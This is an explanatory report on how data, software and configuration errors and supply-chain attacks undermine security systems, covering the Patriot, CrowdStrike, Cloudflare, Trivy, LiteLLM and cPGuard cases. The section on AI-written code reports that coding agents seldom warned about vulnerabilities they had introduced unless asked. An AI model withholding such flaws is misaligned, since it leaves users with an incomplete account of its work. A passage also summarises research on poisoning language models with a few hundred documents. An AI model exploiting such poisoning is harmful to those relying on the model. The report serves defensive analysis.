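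Keeping tests away from live systems would have prevented both the NORAD alarm and the Philadelphia tip. It cannot stop false information from a real source, such as a lying witness or a broken sensor. It also conflicts with the advice of Arp and colleagues to evaluate systems under conditions as realistic as possible, because the most realistic test is one on the live system. Engineers can resolve much of this conflict with a one-way connection, which copies live data into the test system but lets nothing out.

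An expiry date removes a list entry unless someone confirms that it is still needed. This clears entries that nobody deleted after the car was recovered, but it does not help with an entry that was wrong from the start. Ibrahim's entry was less than two months old when police arrested her, so a 90-day limit would not have removed it in time. Expiry also causes missed threats when a clerk forgets to renew the entry for a car that is still missing. If staff respond by renewing everything automatically, outdated entries will stay on the list.

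A right to correction involves the person with the strongest reason to find an error, but that person has to know about the entry to use it. The US government did not notify people on its watchlists. The court accepted that advance notice would help terrorists, so people could seek correction only after they had been harmed. Even then, the redress process that Ibrahim tried was weak. As the court described it, staff reviewed existing records without fresh investigation and might or might not contact the agency that had supplied the name. About a year later, she received a reply saying that records had been modified "where it has been determined that a correction to records is warranted".

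The court ordered a much stronger remedy, requiring every agency to search its own databases, remove the designations from the 2004 form or mark them as erroneous in the same paragraph, and swear that it had done so. This shows what a full correction requires once copies exist. Even so, a right to correction reduces false alarms but not missed threats, because people complain about being wrongly stopped but not about being wrongly let through.

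The guidance from NSA, CISA and partner agencies is the fullest official list of such measures, and it covers honest errors such as duplicates and missing descriptions as well as deliberately poisoned data. Most of the tools it recommends are better at detecting changes than falsehoods. The agencies acknowledge that filtering inaccurate material out of data collected from across the web is a best-effort task, and that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for it. As a rule of thumb, they say that a gradual decline in a system's performance suggests drift and an abrupt one suggests an attack. But human error can also cause an abrupt decline, for example when a supplier switches from miles to kilometres. A team that assumes an attack may then spend days looking for an intruder before it asks the supplier.

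Many organisations rely on monitoring the running system, hoping that bad data will show up as odd inputs or falling accuracy. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI in vehicles, industrial equipment and similar systems. Of these, eleven dealt with monitoring during operation, only three dealt with the integrity of training data or model updates, and none covered the whole life of the data.

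A monitor needs something to compare the live input with, usually the training data. If the training data were already wrong, the monitor treats the error as normal. For example, if developers trained a camera system on mislabelled footage, the monitor will report that new footage resembles the training footage, even though the labels were wrong. It may detect a later symptom of the error or nothing at all. Monitoring a running system therefore does not prove that its earlier data were sound.

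Gopinath and colleagues pieced this pattern together from separate studies, and no single study has followed an error from collection to a missed alarm. They also stress that the pattern is not inevitable. A second sensor, checks during training, or trusted reference data from an independent source can stop it. NORAD officers had such a safeguard in 1979, because the satellites and radars they consulted did not depend on the computer running the test.

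## Programming and configuration errors

Even when its data are correct, a security system makes wrong decisions if the code that handles the data is faulty. A bug is a flaw in code or configuration that makes a system behave differently from what its makers intended. Configuration means the settings and files that control a program but are not part of its code, such as the threshold that cut the laptop off from the network.

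### Bugs, bad specifications and wrong lessons

A program can also do harm while working exactly as specified. In December 1999, the Mars Polar Lander, a US spacecraft, crashed on Mars. Borja (2020) explains in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* that the landing software wrongly registered a touchdown and switched off the engines while the craft was still descending. The software met its specification, so a programmer comparing the two would have found nothing to correct. The fault lay with the engineering process, which had not properly communicated the conditions in which the software would have to work.

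Engineers use verification to check whether they are building a program correctly, which can reveal bugs. To find a bad specification, they need validation, which means checking whether they are building the right program. Chacón Sartori (2025) uses this distinction to discuss AI-written code in *Architectures of Error*.

A learned model can make errors even if its code and specification are both sound. Arp and colleagues' Android malware detector treated the address play.google.com as a sign of a harmless app. To correct this, the detector needed different training examples rather than different code.

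A school's gun-detecting camera could miss a rifle for several reasons, each needing a different repair. If the code cuts off the bottom of each picture, where the rifle was, a programmer can correct it in an afternoon. If the school asked only for handgun detection, someone has to change the requirement first. If the requirement covered rifles but all those in the training footage were held at shoulder height, the team needs new footage and a retrained model. The guard sees the same missed threat in each case, so a team that guesses the cause may spend weeks on the wrong repair.

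Bad specifications are an old problem in defence software. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, found that requirements were often ill-defined and kept changing. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* also criticises tests that used inaccurate models or did not test the whole system together. Borja cites a 2012 survey of safety-critical software which found that most errors were made during design but found only in later testing, when they cost more to correct.

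Bugs also differ in how quickly people notice them. A bug that stops the system halts all of its decisions at once, but people usually notice within minutes. If the system keeps running and gives wrong answers, they may notice only after the harm is done.

### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In 1991 it contained no learned model, but its computer calculated where to look for a target. On February 25, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, the strike also wounded 97 people, and no Patriot missile was fired.

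GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the computer handled time. After the radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate a range gate, the area where the object should appear next. It ignored everything outside that area. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds.

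One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers (its temporary storage) held only 24 bits. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about 0.0001%. Over 100 hours this adds up as follows:

error per tick = 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

ticks in 100 hours = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

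total error = 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated how far the range gate would move in that time:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last figure about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by 50%, which GAO estimates happened after about 20 hours, when the shift was about 137 metres.

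Skeel pointed out that rounding alone does not explain the miss. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the recorded times of both pulses are too small by the same proportion, nearly all of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

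The errors stopped cancelling out because programmers only partly updated the time conversion. When they adapted the 20-year-old software to fast missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting clock time, but did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full 0.34-second error in the result.

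The incomplete change was a bug, since nobody would have intended the program to measure time in two ways at once. The original rounding is harder to fault, because the designers had built the Patriot to shoot down aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound and to stay in one place for only a few hours.

The Army had two weeks' warning. On February 11, the office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours, but officials did not use the data to calculate that limit. They assumed that other users ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time. On February 16 they released corrected software, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without specifying how long that meant.

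By February 25, the battery had been running for over 100 hours. GAO estimated that it could not have tracked a Scud for the last 80 of those hours. Restarting it would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software arrived on February 26.

The vague warning was a mistake in Reason's sense, because the officials carried out their plan but had based it on a wrong belief about how soldiers used the system. It also fell short of reasonable care, because the officials had the figures they needed and, with one multiplication, could have told soldiers to restart the system every few hours.

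US commanders had also decided against attaching data recorders because they feared the recorders might cause a shutdown. Israeli commanders used them, and the data revealed the fault. An earlier correction still might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On July 19, 2024, an update to Falcon, a program that detects attacks on customers' computers, crashed Windows machines that received it. Falcon includes machine-learning models, but its maker, CrowdStrike, says the faulty content consisted of behavioural rules "separate and distinct" from its AI. The case therefore shows how a company can break a security product by updating it, but is not evidence of how well the product's models work.

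CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that the company had introduced in February. The rules were meant to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. A definition file listed 21 fields for each rule to check, but the code that collected data on the computer's activity supplied only 20 values.

This mismatch was a latent condition. For five months, every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to read the missing value.

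The tests had the same gap. Developers ran 12 automated test cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. The new type of rule also passed a stress test, and the first several rules worked on customers' machines, but these successes weren't evidence about the 21st field because none of them used it.

CrowdStrike also had a validator, a program that checks new rules before release. It compared them with the definition file, which wrongly listed 21 values. The people who wrote the rules relied on the same file, so the validator could not catch the error.

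On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific value in the 21st field. To check that value, Falcon read a 21st entry from a list of 20, which meant reading memory past the end of the list. This happened in a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine rather than just one program. The company had not used a staged rollout, in which an update goes to a small group of machines first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. Ten days later, about 99% of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

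CrowdStrike correctly insists that such rules are configuration data, not code, but this distinction affected how they were tested. The company puts each new version of Falcon for Windows through Microsoft's certification tests with the rules current at the time. Rules released later reach customers without going through those tests, even though a faulty rule can crash a machine just as faulty code can.

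### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and helps them keep out bots, which are automated programs. A machine learning model gives each request a bot score, and customers can write rules that block requests with low scores. The model uses a feature file, which lists the traits used to score requests. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it across its whole network so that the model can adapt to new bots.

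According to the post-mortem Cloudflare (2025) published on the day of the outage, engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC so that users could see details of tables they already had access to. The query that built the feature file retrieved a table's columns without specifying the database. After the change, it also returned the columns of the underlying storage tables, so the file contained duplicate rows.

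The bot detector's programmers had reserved a fixed amount of memory, enough for 200 features, when about 60 were in use. The new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120, and Cloudflare does not explain the difference in its post-mortem.

The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that passes requests on to websites, a customer was using. Programmers had not written the new version to handle a file that was too large, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away many legitimate visitors, while customers without such rules noticed nothing.

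Cloudflare treated the failure of the old proxy version as less severe, and at 13:05 its engineers reduced the damage by moving two internal services back to that version. But a shop that blocked bots could have lost customers with either version, and with the old one it had no error page indicating the cause. Cloudflare's email filter also detected spam less accurately because it lost access to information about senders' addresses, though the company found no critical effect on customers.

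The fault was hard to diagnose because engineers were updating the database in stages. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network failed, recovered and failed again, so staff suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down at the same time. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24, nearly three hours after the first errors, and restored every service by 17:06.

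### A data, software or configuration error?

The file contained bad rows, two pieces of code relied on false assumptions, and a change of settings started the failure. Each description points to a different repair:

| If engineers call it | They would | This would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A data error | Remove duplicates and check the file before publishing it | A proxy that still crashes on the next unexpected file |
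| A software error in the query | Name the database in the query | The same assumption in any other query that makes it |
| A software error in the proxy | Reject the bad file and keep using the last good one | A model that works from an ageing list until someone repairs the source |
| A configuration error | Reverse the permissions change and check what depends on the next one | A fragile query and a fragile proxy |

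The permissions change came first, but it is the weakest candidate for an error. It showed users accurate information about their tables, as the engineers intended. The duplicate rows came from a fault in the query. The incident is therefore best described as two software errors, one in the query and one in the new proxy, that a sound configuration change exposed. The old proxy had its own fault, since it assigned a score that meant "bot" when it could not calculate one.

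The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for programmers, identifies the distribution of the configuration file as the root cause. Cloudflare's planned repairs also focus on what happens after a bad file is created. They include checking its own files as strictly as files from users and reviewing how each part of the proxy handles errors. This makes sense because a proxy that can handle any bad file will keep working even if the file came from an error nobody foresaw.

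However, a size limit would not catch every bad file. If the duplicates had brought the file to 120 rows, it would have passed, and the model might have scored traffic using repeated inputs without crashing. It is unknown how much accuracy the model would have lost. A separate check for duplicates, which is part of the data repair, would have caught them.

### Code written by AI

People wrote the faulty code in the Patriot, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Google reports that AI agents, which carry out whole programming tasks, produce 75% of its new code (cited in Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026). In organisations that have adopted such tools, AI writes about half of all code, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*.

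Veracode, which sells security testing, regularly gives AI models ordinary programming tasks and checks the code for four kinds of flaw. In its summer report, 44% of tasks produced code with one of these flaws, a pass rate of 56%. In October, Veracode (2026) reported the first meaningful improvement since 2025. The average pass rate was 62%, and the best two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, reached 73%.

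Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, found that nearly all of the gain was in log injection, a flaw that lets an outsider plant false entries in a program's records. This progress is useful for security systems because many of them use those records as input. Pass rates for weak encryption and database attacks hardly changed, at about 87% and 84%. The rate for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, rose only from 15% to 18%. Vonk also notes that Veracode's announcement did not give the number of tasks, so it is hard to tell how much a change of a few points means.

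Other tests give very different rates. In *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that four models produced working code for 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw each task was designed to test for. Lagonsin notes that Checkmarx, a security company, paid for the study. By contrast, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis that found a detectable flaw in about 12% of 7,703 AI-written files in public collections.

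Part of the gap arises because researchers choose test tasks that offer an opportunity for a flaw, whereas many ordinary files offer none. Another part may come from weak detection. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a solver, a program that can prove mathematically whether a flaw is exploitable, and found flaws in 55.8% of AI-written samples. Six industry scanning tools together missed 97.8% of the flaws the solver had proved. If the scanner used on the public files was no better, the 12% figure is far too low.

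These rates don't show that AI writes worse code than people, because that comparison would require giving human programmers the same tasks. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) repeats an estimate that AI-written code has 2.7 times as many vulnerabilities as human code, but the estimate comes from secondary analyses of Veracode's data. The tests also look mainly for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The Patriot and Cloudflare bugs caused failures without any attacker, so a security scan might well have missed both.

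Sun and colleagues come closest to showing how a human error can spread through AI-written code. They took 20 programming tasks from real projects in C and C++, two languages in which a missing check can let a program read or write the wrong memory. For each task, they removed a piece of code where programmers had once left such a flaw and asked an agent to fill the gap. They ran each task in two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere contained the necessary check and one where it did not. They built the program and ran an input known to trigger the flaw.

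All five models wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. The average difference was 35.4 percentage points, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the share of secure results fell from 91% to 42%. The gap widened when the researchers told agents to follow the project's style. A general reminder about security raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share in insecure projects to 68%, still below the 100% it reached in secure ones. Insecure surrounding code had a much smaller effect, 7.8 points, when agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones they didn't need to use.

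The agents could often find the flaws they had just written. When the researchers asked whether the new code contained any bugs, three of the models correctly identified the bug in 69.9% of cases. When not asked, the agents rarely warned about the flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its flawed answers, and three of the five models never did.

### Whose error is a flaw in AI-written code?

A model cannot commit a human error as defined here, so classifying a fault in code it wrote depends on which person, if any, departed from reasonable care. For example, an engineer at a camera company might ask an agent for code that reads video files. The agent copies the structure of a neighbouring function that lacks a length check, and the company releases the new code with the same flaw.

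If the engineer released the code without any security check, that was an error, because published tests had shown that such flaws are common. If the engineer and a colleague reviewed the code and ran suitable tests, but the flaw was too obscure to find, neither made an error. The programmer who left out the original check may have made one years earlier. If managers abolished reviews to save time, they made the main error.

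Chacón Sartori similarly concludes that people are responsible for what happens after a model produces code, including how they test it, how they combine it with other code and how critical a job they give it. He recommends recording the prompts and model versions used, which would at least show later investigators who decided what.

He also argues that a model cannot recognise its own failures unless people define them. Sun and colleagues' results weaken that claim, since a plain question about bugs was enough for agents to recognise their errors in most cases. The results also raise the standard of care, because a team that never asks has skipped a precaution that takes almost no effort. But the researchers asked only agents whose code was flawed, so the results do not show how often the same review would raise false alarms about sound code. A model reviewing its own code may also miss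 the same errors it missed when writing it.

People may skip checks because the code looks finished. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Trent argues that human review cannot keep up with the volume of AI-written code, and that companies need automatic checks that block unsafe code before release. Trent is probably right about the volume, but if scanners miss as much as *Broken by Default* found, automatic checks cannot simply replace reviewers. A company may have to release code only as fast as it can check it.

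### Checks, tests, kill switches and proofs

A program should check files from its own company as strictly as files from outside. Programmers often omit these checks because they trust the source, but CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both produced the bad files that caused their outages. Within a week of its outage, CrowdStrike added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of a list. That check would have prevented the crash even with the mismatch, the wildcard tests and the faulty validator. The program also needs a safe response when a file fails the check, such as continuing to use the previous file.

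Testers should give each field a value that makes the program read it in at least one test. CrowdStrike now requires this for all its rule types, and 21 fields can take as few as 21 tests. Testing every combination of wildcard and specific values would take about two million tests (2²¹), so some faults that depend on combinations will remain. Tests also need to vary other conditions, such as running time and the number of features. The Patriot needed a test that ran for days, which the Army carried out after the war, and Cloudflare's proxy needed one with 201 features.

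A kill switch turns off one function without stopping the rest of the system. Cloudflare plans to add more of them. With such a switch, its engineers could have turned off bot scoring and let traffic through unscored, which is appropriate only if the function should fail open rather than closed. They would still have needed to know which function to turn off, and they were not confident about the cause until 13:37. The switch also has to work during an outage. In this one, most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed. A remote switch also cannot help a machine that crashes before it can receive instructions.

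Machine-checked proof covers every possible input, not just the sample that testing covers. An engineer states a property mathematically, and a computer checks a proof that the code always has it. The method suits small, critical parts, such as the code that reads a rule file. An attempt to prove that Falcon never read beyond its list would have failed at the 21st field and exposed the bug.

But a proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. A proof that CrowdStrike's validator agreed with the definition file could have succeeded even though the code supplied one value fewer than the file specified. A proof that the Patriot's clock was accurate enough for a few hours of running would have been no help after 100 hours. The Mars lander could still have crashed even if its software had been proved to meet its specification.

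### How fast an update should spread

Staged rollout limits the harm from errors that every earlier check missed, but it also delays protection. The delay is a serious drawback in security, where attackers may already be using the weakness that an update closes. Trent cites a case in which attackers exploited a newly disclosed flaw within four days. Delay was also dangerous in the Patriot case, where the corrected software took ten days to reach Dhahran and arrived a day too late.

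Suppose a company has 1,000,000 machines online and releases an update that crashes every machine it reaches. If it sends the update everywhere at once, it may lose all 1,000,000. If it sends the update to 1% first, waits an hour and stops when those machines crash, it loses 10,000. The first stage may fail to reveal the problem, so the general formula is:

expected machines hit = first stage + (1 − chance of detection) × remaining machines

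With a 99% chance of detection, the result is 10,000 + 0.01 × 990,000, or 19,900. With a 90% chance, it is 109,000. Monitoring quality therefore matters more than shrinking the first stage further.

To compare this benefit with the harm from delay, suppose that one update in 1,000 is this bad. Releasing updates to every machine at once then crashes an average of 1,000 machines per update, compared with about 20 with the 1% stage and 99% detection. If a break-in does as much harm as a crash, the one-hour delay is worthwhile unless attackers would break into more than about 980 of the waiting machines in that hour. If attackers need four days to exploit a flaw, one hour is about 1% of the available time. During a fast-spreading attack, the company may be right to shorten the wait to a few minutes.

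Cloudflare had good reason to distribute new files fast, because bots change their behaviour quickly. It built a file every five minutes, which left time to try each one on a small part of the network first. An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first customer errors, so a three-minute trial would probably have exposed the crash before the file spread.

The engineers were changing the database in stages, but each updated part could produce a file for the entire network. A staged rollout limits harm only if the effects of the change stay within the first group of machines.

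Small first stages also miss rare faults. If a bug crashes one machine in 10,000, a group of 10,000 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one that crashes. Even then, staff may dismiss a single crash as unrelated. The first group should therefore include many kinds of machine, not just the company's own new laptops.

Faults that leave the system running are even harder to detect this way. Under its new procedure, CrowdStrike watches for crashes, slow machines and sudden increases in false alarms. An update that made Falcon miss a type of attack would cause none of these on the machines in the first stage. To find such a fault, the company has to run harmless copies of known attacks on some of those machines and confirm that Falcon still detects them.

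Urgent advice can sometimes reach users sooner than an urgent update. The Army's message reached Patriot users five days before the updated software did, and an instruction to restart every eight hours would have required no new code. Security companies can likewise tell customers to switch off a vulnerable function while the corrected version goes through its first stage.

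## Malicious code and the mistakes that let it in

The Patriot, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures were unintentional. Other failures begin with malicious code, which someone deliberately places in a system to make it serve somebody other than its owner. The attacker makes no error, so it is not obvious that tampering belongs under human error.

### Is tampering a human error?

Malicious code arguably belongs in a report on human error because the attack needed an opening, a person left that opening, and reasonable care would have closed it. Suppose an intruder logs in to a company's malware detector using the account of an administrator who left two years earlier, and adds a malicious program to the list of exempted software. The intruder acted deliberately, so the human error was the failure to close the old account.

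Attacks usually need an opening, which Avižienis and colleagues treat as an existing fault. But some openings are functions the system needs, not faults. A malware detector has to accept updates, and an administrator has to be able to change its settings. An intruder can exploit that access by bribing the administrator.

People leave most of the openings for malicious code, since they write the software and choose its settings, but they may have good reasons. For example, a vendor that lets customers send in suspicious files gets early samples of new malware, though attackers can send in misleading files the same way. Refusing all customer files would make the vendor's detector worse at catching malware.

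The claim about reasonable care is the weakest part of the argument, because people can leave an opening for an intruder even when everyone has taken reasonable care. A vendor might keep the key for approving its updates in a sealed hardware device from a reputable maker, require two employees to be present to use it, install every update to the device on the day it appears, and have outside experts test the arrangement each year. An intruder could still get in through a flaw in the device that nobody else knows about and that the maker's own careful tests missed.

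For a missile-warning system, perhaps the vendor should have used two devices from different makers. But after any attack, one can name another precaution that would have stopped it, and nobody can meet a standard that requires all of them.

Tampering is therefore not a human error, and a successful attack does not prove that the defenders made one. If a defender's omission let the attacker in, that omission is a human error, and it was one before the attack. Leaving a former employee's account open, for example, is equally careless whether or not anyone ever uses it.

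### What an attacker can alter

An attacker can change a security system's decisions by altering its training data, its model file, its program code or the channel that delivers its updates.

| What the attacker alters | Effect on the system's decisions | An omission that would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The next version of the model learns a false lesson, such as treating one family of malware as harmless | Nobody records who supplied each example |
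| Model file, which holds the numbers the model has learned | Scores change as soon as the system loads the file, although the data and the code remain correct | The system loads the file without checking that it is the one the developers approved |
| Program code | The code can ignore the model's score or change the threshold, or leave every decision alone and steal data | One account can change the code without review |
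| Update channel | The attacker can replace the model or the code on every customer's machine | One key is enough to publish an update to everyone |

Changes to a model file are especially hard to spot by eye, because a reviewer can make sense of an altered line of code but not of one altered number among millions.

*Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment for the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT), counts a vulnerability as specific to AI only if it would not exist without AI. By that test, weaknesses in training data and model files are mostly specific to AI. Weaknesses in program code and update channels are ordinary software problems, and the major attacks of 2026 described below all exploited ordinary software weaknesses.

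Poisoned data are false training data that someone supplies on purpose. Unlike a person who mislabels data by mistake, the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of every size they tested, even though the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The success of screening varies widely. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that caught at least 90% of poisoned examples in each of 19 tests, while three other filters averaged between 7% and 47%. *SAGE* (2026) reports that professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned examples that had correct labels. Even a good filter may miss too many, since *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks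 on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) found that a few dozen remaining examples could be enough for an attack to work.

A malware detector differs from the language and speech models in these tests, so the figures may not apply to it. They still suggest that a vendor should control who can contribute training data instead of relying on screening to remove bad data.

### Trivy, March 2026

Trivy is a free automated scanner from Aqua Security that searches other software for known vulnerabilities. It is not an AI system, but the case applies to AI-controlled security systems because their makers use the same kinds of build services, access keys and download sites. Customers also give both kinds of program wide access to the machines they protect. The attackers did not exploit the way Trivy scans, so replacing it with a learned model would not have stopped them.

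Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the service that automatically builds and releases Trivy. They stole an access token (a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password) with extensive rights over the project.

On March 1 the Trivy team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials (passwords, keys and tokens). The replacement was incomplete, so some of the old credentials still worked and the attackers kept their access for another 18 days.

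On March 19, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers began publishing malicious releases, including Trivy version 0.69.4. They also tampered with a companion tool that developers use to run Trivy automatically each time they build their software. Developers choose a version of this tool by its label, and the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 labels to malicious code, so even a team that had chosen an old version years before and never changed it received the malware.

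The malicious code collected passwords and keys from the machines it ran on. The genuine scan also ran, so users saw the results they expected, and a test of Trivy's accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

The team removed the malicious releases after about three hours but had not shut the attackers out. Many people download Trivy from Docker Hub, a public library. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that at 03:26 UTC on March 20, after the first cleanup, the attackers pointed Trivy's "latest" label there at malicious content again. Two days later they uploaded two more malicious versions, which stayed up until early on March 23. Because the attackers used Aqua Security's own credentials, Docker could not tell their uploads from the company's normal activity.

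It is hard to say whether the original misconfiguration was an error without knowing how clearly the build service warned about the setting. The failure to replace every credential is easier to judge. The team knew that someone had stolen a powerful token, so reasonable care required it to find every credential the thief might have reached. If the team had a full list and overlooked an entry, the failure was a lapse in Reason's sense. If it had no such list, its plan was inadequate and the failure was a mistake.

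Aqua Security found no sign that the attack affected its paid products. The company builds them separately and adopts new versions of the free Trivy only after a delay and a security review. The delay gave some of the protection of a staged rollout, because other people discovered the malware first.

The damage spread beyond Trivy's users. *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign*, an official CSA Singapore advisory named after the suspected attackers, lists tools from the security company Checkmarx among those compromised in the same campaign. Another was LiteLLM, which gives developers a single way to use more than 100 language models. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean AI developer forum, attackers used a token they had stolen through Trivy to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM in March.

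### LiteLLM, October 2026

A security company could use LiteLLM to send alerts to a language model for analysis, although LiteLLM is not itself a security system. It also stores the keys to its users' accounts with AI providers, which makes it a valuable target. Its developers announced a new release process after the March attack and moved releases to a separate code repository. In October an attacker published another malicious version.

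*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October case to an earlier omission. On May 27 someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to an internal system. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and identified the key as one they had to revoke, but nobody revoked it. This looks like a lapse, because the staff chose the right remedy but didn't carry it out. It is also a clear departure from reasonable care, because they knew the key had been public and revoking it would have made any copy useless.

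The key kept working for another 136 days. On October 10 the attacker used it to enter the internal system, an experimental platform on which AI agents proposed changes to code. The agents needed a token for GitHub, the service where LiteLLM keeps its code. Whoever set up the platform had given it a token from the organisation owner's account, and that token gave control over every repository. A token that allowed only proposals would have been enough for the agents and much less useful to the attacker.

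The attacker used the owner's token to obtain two engineers' tokens and tried to alter the project that handles LiteLLM's releases. The approval rules blocked the change at first, so the attacker had to use the owner's token to override them, a step more likely to attract attention.

Publishing the release required one more approval. Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account, which works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week, the developers had relaxed this rule to release fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

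Keeping the original rule would probably not have prevented the release, because, as Wang points out, the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. That would have left a more conspicuous trace in the logs, so the attack might have been detected earlier. Revoking the key in May would have blocked this route entirely.

The malicious version appeared on the main public library of Python software at about 11:40 UTC on October 21 and stayed there for less than two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is likely to be smaller, because one organisation can download a program many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service.

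### cPGuard, November 2026

cPGuard is a security suite for web hosting servers, with a malware scanner and a firewall. An attack on it in November 2026 shows what a stolen update key can do, and also how hard it can be to decide whether anyone made an error.

Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, reports that the attacker first ordered a free trial of cPGuard under a false identity and studied how the software communicated with its maker, OPSSHIELD. The attacker then broke into the company's billing and licensing server and copied the records of about 7,900 customers. Between 02:04 and 02:09 UTC on November 2, the attacker uploaded fake updates to the storage that customers' servers used to fetch new versions. About 2,950 servers installed them over roughly the next 70 minutes.

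The fake update ran with full administrator rights on each server. It collected password records and access keys, and installed a backdoor. The attacker did not need to understand how cPGuard detects malware. If cPGuard had used a learned model, the attacker could have used the same access to replace or disable the model.

OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) says that the attacker used compromised credentials and that the company detected the attack within 12 hours. By November 4, the company still did not know how the attacker had obtained the update key or gained control of the billing server. It had found and patched two possible ways in, but its logs did not record the request that gave the attacker access.

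Until those facts are known, nobody can say whether human error led to the break-in. If an employee left the update key in a file on the billing server, that was probably a human error. If the attacker used a flaw that neither OPSSHIELD nor its suppliers could reasonably have found, the case resembles that of the invented vendor with the sealed device.

About ten hours passed between the first probe and the fake update. OPSSHIELD attributes this speed partly to attackers' use of AI tools, though it has published no direct evidence that this attacker used them. A company that reads its security logs once a week cannot interrupt a ten-hour attack. As such attacks become common, weekly checks may no longer meet the standard of care.

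### Signatures, build records and Thompson's compiler

A digital signature lets customers check an update before they install it. The vendor uses a private key to compute the signature from the file, and the customer's software checks it with a matching public key. If anyone has altered the file since the vendor signed it, the check fails. The method works equally well for program code and model files.

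Signing is most useful when the vendor keeps the private key away from the servers that distribute its updates. An intruder who controls only those servers can then replace a file but cannot sign the replacement.

But a signature proves only who held the key, and the holder may be dishonest. In October, LiteLLM's official release process signed the malicious version. MacDonald's *WordPress Supply Chain Attacks* describes attacks on three makers of add-ons for WordPress, a program for running websites. The attacks exposed more than a million sites to malicious updates with a valid vendor signature. A signature also cannot show whether developers trained a model on poisoned data.

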